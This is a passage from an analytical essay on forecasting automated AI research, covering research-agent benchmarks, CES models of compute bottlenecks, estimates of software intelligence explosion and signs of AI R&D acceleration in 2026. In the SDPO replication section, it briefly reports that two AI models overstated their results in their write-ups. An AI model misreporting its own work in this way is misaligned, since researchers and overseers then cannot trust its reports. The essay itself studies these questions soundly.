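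The experiment doesn't show how much each failure weakened the agent's paper. A version of the oracle test could help measure this. Researchers could give an agent the original paper's experimental results and ask for conclusions, which would test inference alone. They could also give it the paper's experimental design and let it do the rest. If the agent then produced a good paper, its choice of experiments would have been the main problem.

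### Matching a human invention

Agents have done better when the goal is a single number that they can check quickly. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April 2026. It cautions that useful ideas for the task may already be in the agents' training data.

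The company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest without internet access and found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Because the models differed at every stage, it would be hard to attribute a better score to any one stage.

Agents were much less reliable when they had to replace the central idea of a paper. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five machine-learning papers, removed each paper's method and kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison. An agent running on GPT-5 beat those older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the paper's own method. This success shows that the model can sometimes find a good idea, and that its average score understates what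 it can do with several attempts.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested newer models on a harder version of the problem. The agents had to invent a training technique that matched the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in GPU time.

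Owen (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen SDPO in training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the 2% may understate what it could otherwise do. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a failure of inference or honest reporting but doesn't explain why their techniques were weak.

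These scores can't show whether the agents thought of the wrong ideas, tested good ideas badly, or misread the results and dropped something that worked, because each would lead to a low score. The test also used only one human technique, and a different one might have been easier or harder to match.

Two newer models did better, but they already knew of SDPO from their training, so their scores don't measure invention. They still fell short of the full gain, so if they tried to use what they knew, part of the difficulty must be getting a known idea to work. A fairer test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol a description of SDPO and repeat the experiment. If it then matched the human result, it had lacked the idea. If it still fell short, the problem would be at least partly in how it ran or interpreted its experiments.

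## What the split implies for forecasts of automated research

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 70% for GPT-5 in 2025 to 95% for GPT-5.4 in November 2026. A forecast that agents will soon speed up research dramatically follows from these gains only if the gains can continue, if they carry over to questions that nobody has answered, and if faster work at one stage speeds up research as a whole.

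### How far better search can go

By the product formula, an agent that finds the decisive evidence for 40% of questions and answers 75% of those correctly succeeds 30% of the time. Finding the evidence for 80% of questions would double the success rate to 60%. Even perfect search could not raise it above 75%, so a forecast based only on the two scores could overestimate further gains.

The ceiling rises if the agent gets better at using evidence. GPT-5.4 has already passed the ceiling that GPT-4.1 set on BrowseComp-Plus with oracle evidence. Forecasters can therefore use a ceiling to identify which skill has to improve next, but not to predict when progress will stop.

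Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach this limit within years or even months. They put many benchmarks and models on a single numerical scale so that researchers can still measure progress after the older tests become too easy. This helps researchers avoid mistaking a benchmark's limit for a slowdown in progress, but a single number can't show whether searching or reasoning improved.

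### Questions with no published answer

The answer to a BrowseComp question is already written down somewhere, and the question's clues let an agent recognise it. An agent working on an open question may have to produce the evidence itself, and it will not find a page that confirms its answer.

Skills such as reading the literature and keeping track of what each source showed should carry over, but others may not. Agents seem to need some idea of a solution before they can find the paper that would suggest it, and searching helped them recognise recent research trends but not predict the next ones.

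AI can answer some questions that have no published answer. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check a formal proof, so agents working on mathematics can make many attempts and keep one that works. Ideas are harder to check in machine learning, where experiments use expensive computing time and give noisy results, and in laboratory science, where experiments can take weeks. How well an agent's skills transfer to another field may therefore depend largely on how easily it can check its ideas there.

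Benchmarks based on AI research are closer to what a forecaster wants to predict, but they have flaws too. In a July 2026 note, METR points out that most tests of improving training algorithms have no human score for comparison, or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. The tasks are also often unlike those at leading companies. An agent might do well on a textbook problem and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised.

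### When one input holds back the rest

Even a real improvement at one stage may do little for research as a whole if another stage can't keep up. Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is cognitive work by people or AI. The weight α determines how much the pace depends on computing power at the starting point, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below 0, a fixed supply of either input limits the pace, however much the other grows. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is below 0.

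With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula becomes:

Y = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

If both inputs start at 1, the pace also starts at 1. Doubling cognitive work alone raises the pace to 2 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 1.33. Ten times as much cognitive work raises it to 1.82, and no amount can raise it above 2. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

Scientists report signs of a bottleneck like this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research, but also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

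Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would leave time for at most about 18% more work. A growing backlog also doesn't mean that testing has stalled, since people can test more hypotheses than before and still think of them faster than they test them. Still, the survey fits Hall's report in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory.

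Usage data show a similar imbalance. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Gains in those tasks may have a limited effect if other essential tasks remain slow. But scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, so it already has some influence on the direction of research.

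### Does computing power limit AI research?

Computing power for experiments may be the scarce input in AI research. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Sceptics reply that new ideas need testing, which takes computing power.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the sceptical argument using the CES function, then argues against it. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar and the weights were equal, unlimited cognitive work could speed up progress only about sixfold.

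The table shows what the CES function implies for other values of ρ, with equal weights and a fixed amount of computing power. A speed of 1 is the current pace.

| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 10 times the cognitive work | Speed with 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
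| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

With ten times the cognitive work, the speeds are fairly close, but the value of ρ matters much more in forecasts where AI multiplies that work a thousandfold.

Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Forethought also finds an upper limit below 10 implausible, because abundant cognitive work would allow researchers to design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low limit. It gives a 10–40% chance of a very large software explosion, which it defines as at least a 100,000-fold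 increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

The assumption of equal weights matters about as much as ρ. At ρ = −0.2, the upper limit is 32 with equal weights, about 3 if computing power has a weight of 0.8, and about 3,000 if it has a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0.8 means that 1% more computing power would currently raise the pace by 0.8%. A forecast therefore depends on both how scarce computing power already is and how easily cognitive work can replace it.

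### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how much more computing power a company uses per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages.

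One version of the model put the elasticity of substitution between computing power and cognitive work at 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. A second version gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra cognitive work is useless without more experiments.

The difference comes from what counts as an input. The first version counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The second counts experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs, which grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages.

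Both estimates are weak, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they want to estimate. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

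The choice between the two versions has large consequences for forecasts. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate:

growth in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort from the CES function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ describes how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If it is below 1, an explosion requires φ > 1. They find that implausible because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

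Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether progress requires experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Forethought argues that it doesn't, because the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, since a growing number of researchers could have made up for having fewer large experiments.

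### Learning from small experiments

Companies can partly avoid the bottleneck if small experiments predict what will happen in large ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size is equally informative, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. They treat the multiplier as fixed, but AI that designed better small experiments might raise it.

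Some methods are hard to judge from small experiments because their benefits grow with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. In a small experiment, the method would look hardly worth using.

The same effect can distort forecasts made from past progress. Researchers often summarise the prospects for an explosion with a number called r:

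r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If AI does all the research and r is above 1, progress speeds up, because the extra AI work more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites central estimates of r of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI and describes the evidence on computing bottlenecks as mixed.

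Davidson gives another hypothetical example to show how r can be overestimated. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the successor, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which would make the new ones 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an explosion without new hardware.

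Davidson thinks the necessary correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But even a small correction matters if r is close to 1. In the invented example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter, and a correction of that size would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9.

### Where research judgement fits

Recent tests of research agents suggest that choosing good experiments is a major weakness, but the basic CES function doesn't separate this from other cognitive work. A simple extension does:

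pace = T × [½E^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here E is engineering work, K is still computing power for experiments, and T is the average value of an experiment, which depends on research judgement. At ρ = −1, doubling E raises the pace by a third, while doubling T doubles the pace with the same computing power.

This makes improvements in search direction especially valuable, but T may have limits of its own. If 40% of an agent's experiments could settle the question they address, choosing experiments perfectly would multiply the number of useful ones by only 2.5. Better ideas might also make each useful result worth more, and that gain is harder to put a limit on.

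Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times, which is above the limit of 5.7 that the CES function gives for any amount of cognitive work at ρ = −0.4. Either the guess is too high, or estimates based on the number of workers don't apply to their quality. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a forecast that treats better judgement as simply more labour could miss a large effect.

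Two recent economic models separate some of these inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training, and for running AI researchers. A shortage of any of them can weaken the feedback from better AI to better algorithms. If agents could write code but not choose worthwhile experiments, human labour would be in short supply, because people would still have to choose the experiments.

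*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that can't fully replace one another. As technology improves, AI needs less computing power for the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The model gives these two effects separate strengths. Searching the literature with less computing power would be an efficiency gain, while learning to choose a research direction would remove a task from the human-only share. If that task is essential and still requires people, efficiency gains alone will eventually stop helping much. By design, the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can show when AI work could replace human work but not whether hardware would then become the limit.

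### Interpreting the faster progress of 2026

By one measure, AI progress has recently become much faster. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

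*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the rapid fall than AI beginning to speed up its own development. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the new models may combine two years of human research with computing power that the company had not yet used. If so, the rapid fall would be partly catching up and might not last.

The history of the measure makes this plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text. He reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that it is.

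Pretraining loss also can't distinguish better searching from better reasoning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference.

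Broader measures of capability didn't speed up in the same way. METR hypothesizes in a research note that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This shows that models can improve a great deal without enormous training runs. But it doesn't show that research could speed up without more computing power for experiments, which Anthropic may have needed to find the better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

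Some of the progress that people credit to algorithms may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, so the experiment may understate the benefit of methods that help mainly in large runs. If the result holds at larger scales, forecasts should give more weight to how quickly AI can produce and select training data, and less to how quickly it can invent new algorithms.

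### Has AI sped up its own development?

Based on an outside assessment by METR, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the underlying evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

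In a comment on the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause, which is training models to reason at length. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced such models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which nostalgebraist argues may be the same effect arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly attributes faster progress on three of four measures to reasoning models.

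These explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method may raise the rate of progress once and then leave it roughly constant. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate could keep rising until computing power or some other input limits it. A single doubling is consistent with both explanations, so we can't tell from it which one is right.

### When everything improves together

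The split may be a poor guide to how fast automated research will progress, because one general advance can improve every skill at once. A better model may choose better searches, design better experiments and draw sounder conclusions. A forecaster who predicted each skill separately would then miss the common cause of these improvements.

In the earlier example of a research agent, the chances of choosing a good experiment, running it properly and interpreting it correctly were 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to a 29% chance of success. If a new model halves the failure rate at each stage, the chances become 0.7, 0.95 and 0.9, and the overall chance of success rises to 60%. If it halves the failure rate only in choosing the experiment, the overall chance rises to 50%.

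Some evidence supports such a common cause. Ho and colleagues placed models on a single scale across a wide range of tests, which suggests that many abilities tend to rise together. Stronger agents on BrowseComp-Plus also tend to find more evidence and use it better. But a shared trend doesn't prove that one improvement caused all the gains, since companies work on many skills at once. Small search agents trained on final answers alone missed improvements in query writing that a more specific reward could produce.

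The objection is strong enough that forecasts shouldn't treat gathering and integration as independent. The split is more useful for identifying what a general improvement in models would leave unchanged, such as the number of GPUs or the speed of laboratory equipment, although a better model may make better use of both. For forecasting the speed of research, separating a model's abilities from these outside inputs probably matters more than separating gathering from integration.

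### Measurements that would help

A forecaster could test the common-cause objection by comparing several generations of models on fresh questions, once with their own searches and once with frozen evidence. If gains in the two conditions rise and fall together, a single trend may be enough for the forecast. If gains on frozen evidence slow while gains with the models' own searches continue, progress depends increasingly on search and may be approaching a ceiling.

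A similar experiment could measure how strongly computing power limits research agents. Researchers would run an older and a newer model on the same research tasks, each with a small and a large computing budget, and measure how quickly they made progress. In the CES function, ρ is below 0 if extra cognitive work multiplies the pace of progress by more when computing power is plentiful. At ρ = −1 with equal weights, doubling cognitive work multiplies the pace by 1.33 with the original computing power and by 1.5 with twice as much. If the multiplier were the same at both budgets, ρ would be 0. A newer model differs from an older one in quality as well as in the amount of work it can do, but comparing them is closer to what a forecaster needs than data on factory workers.

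The research tasks would have to remain difficult for the newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. METR cites two estimates of the productivity gain, about fourfold in an Anthropic report and about twofold in its own work, and says both reports recommend caution.

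Companies could supply some of the missing figures. Whitfill and Wu needed yearly data on computing power for research, separate from training. Davidson wants companies to publish how well new algorithms perform with the previous year's computing power, which would correct estimates of r. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates computing power and how much of its AI research is done by AI.

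The share of research that AI performs would be more informative if companies broke it down by type of work. An AI that writes 95% of the code but chooses none of the experiments leaves a very different bottleneck from one that does half of each. Separate figures for choosing, running and interpreting experiments would show whether AI is taking over research judgement or mainly reducing the effort that engineering takes.
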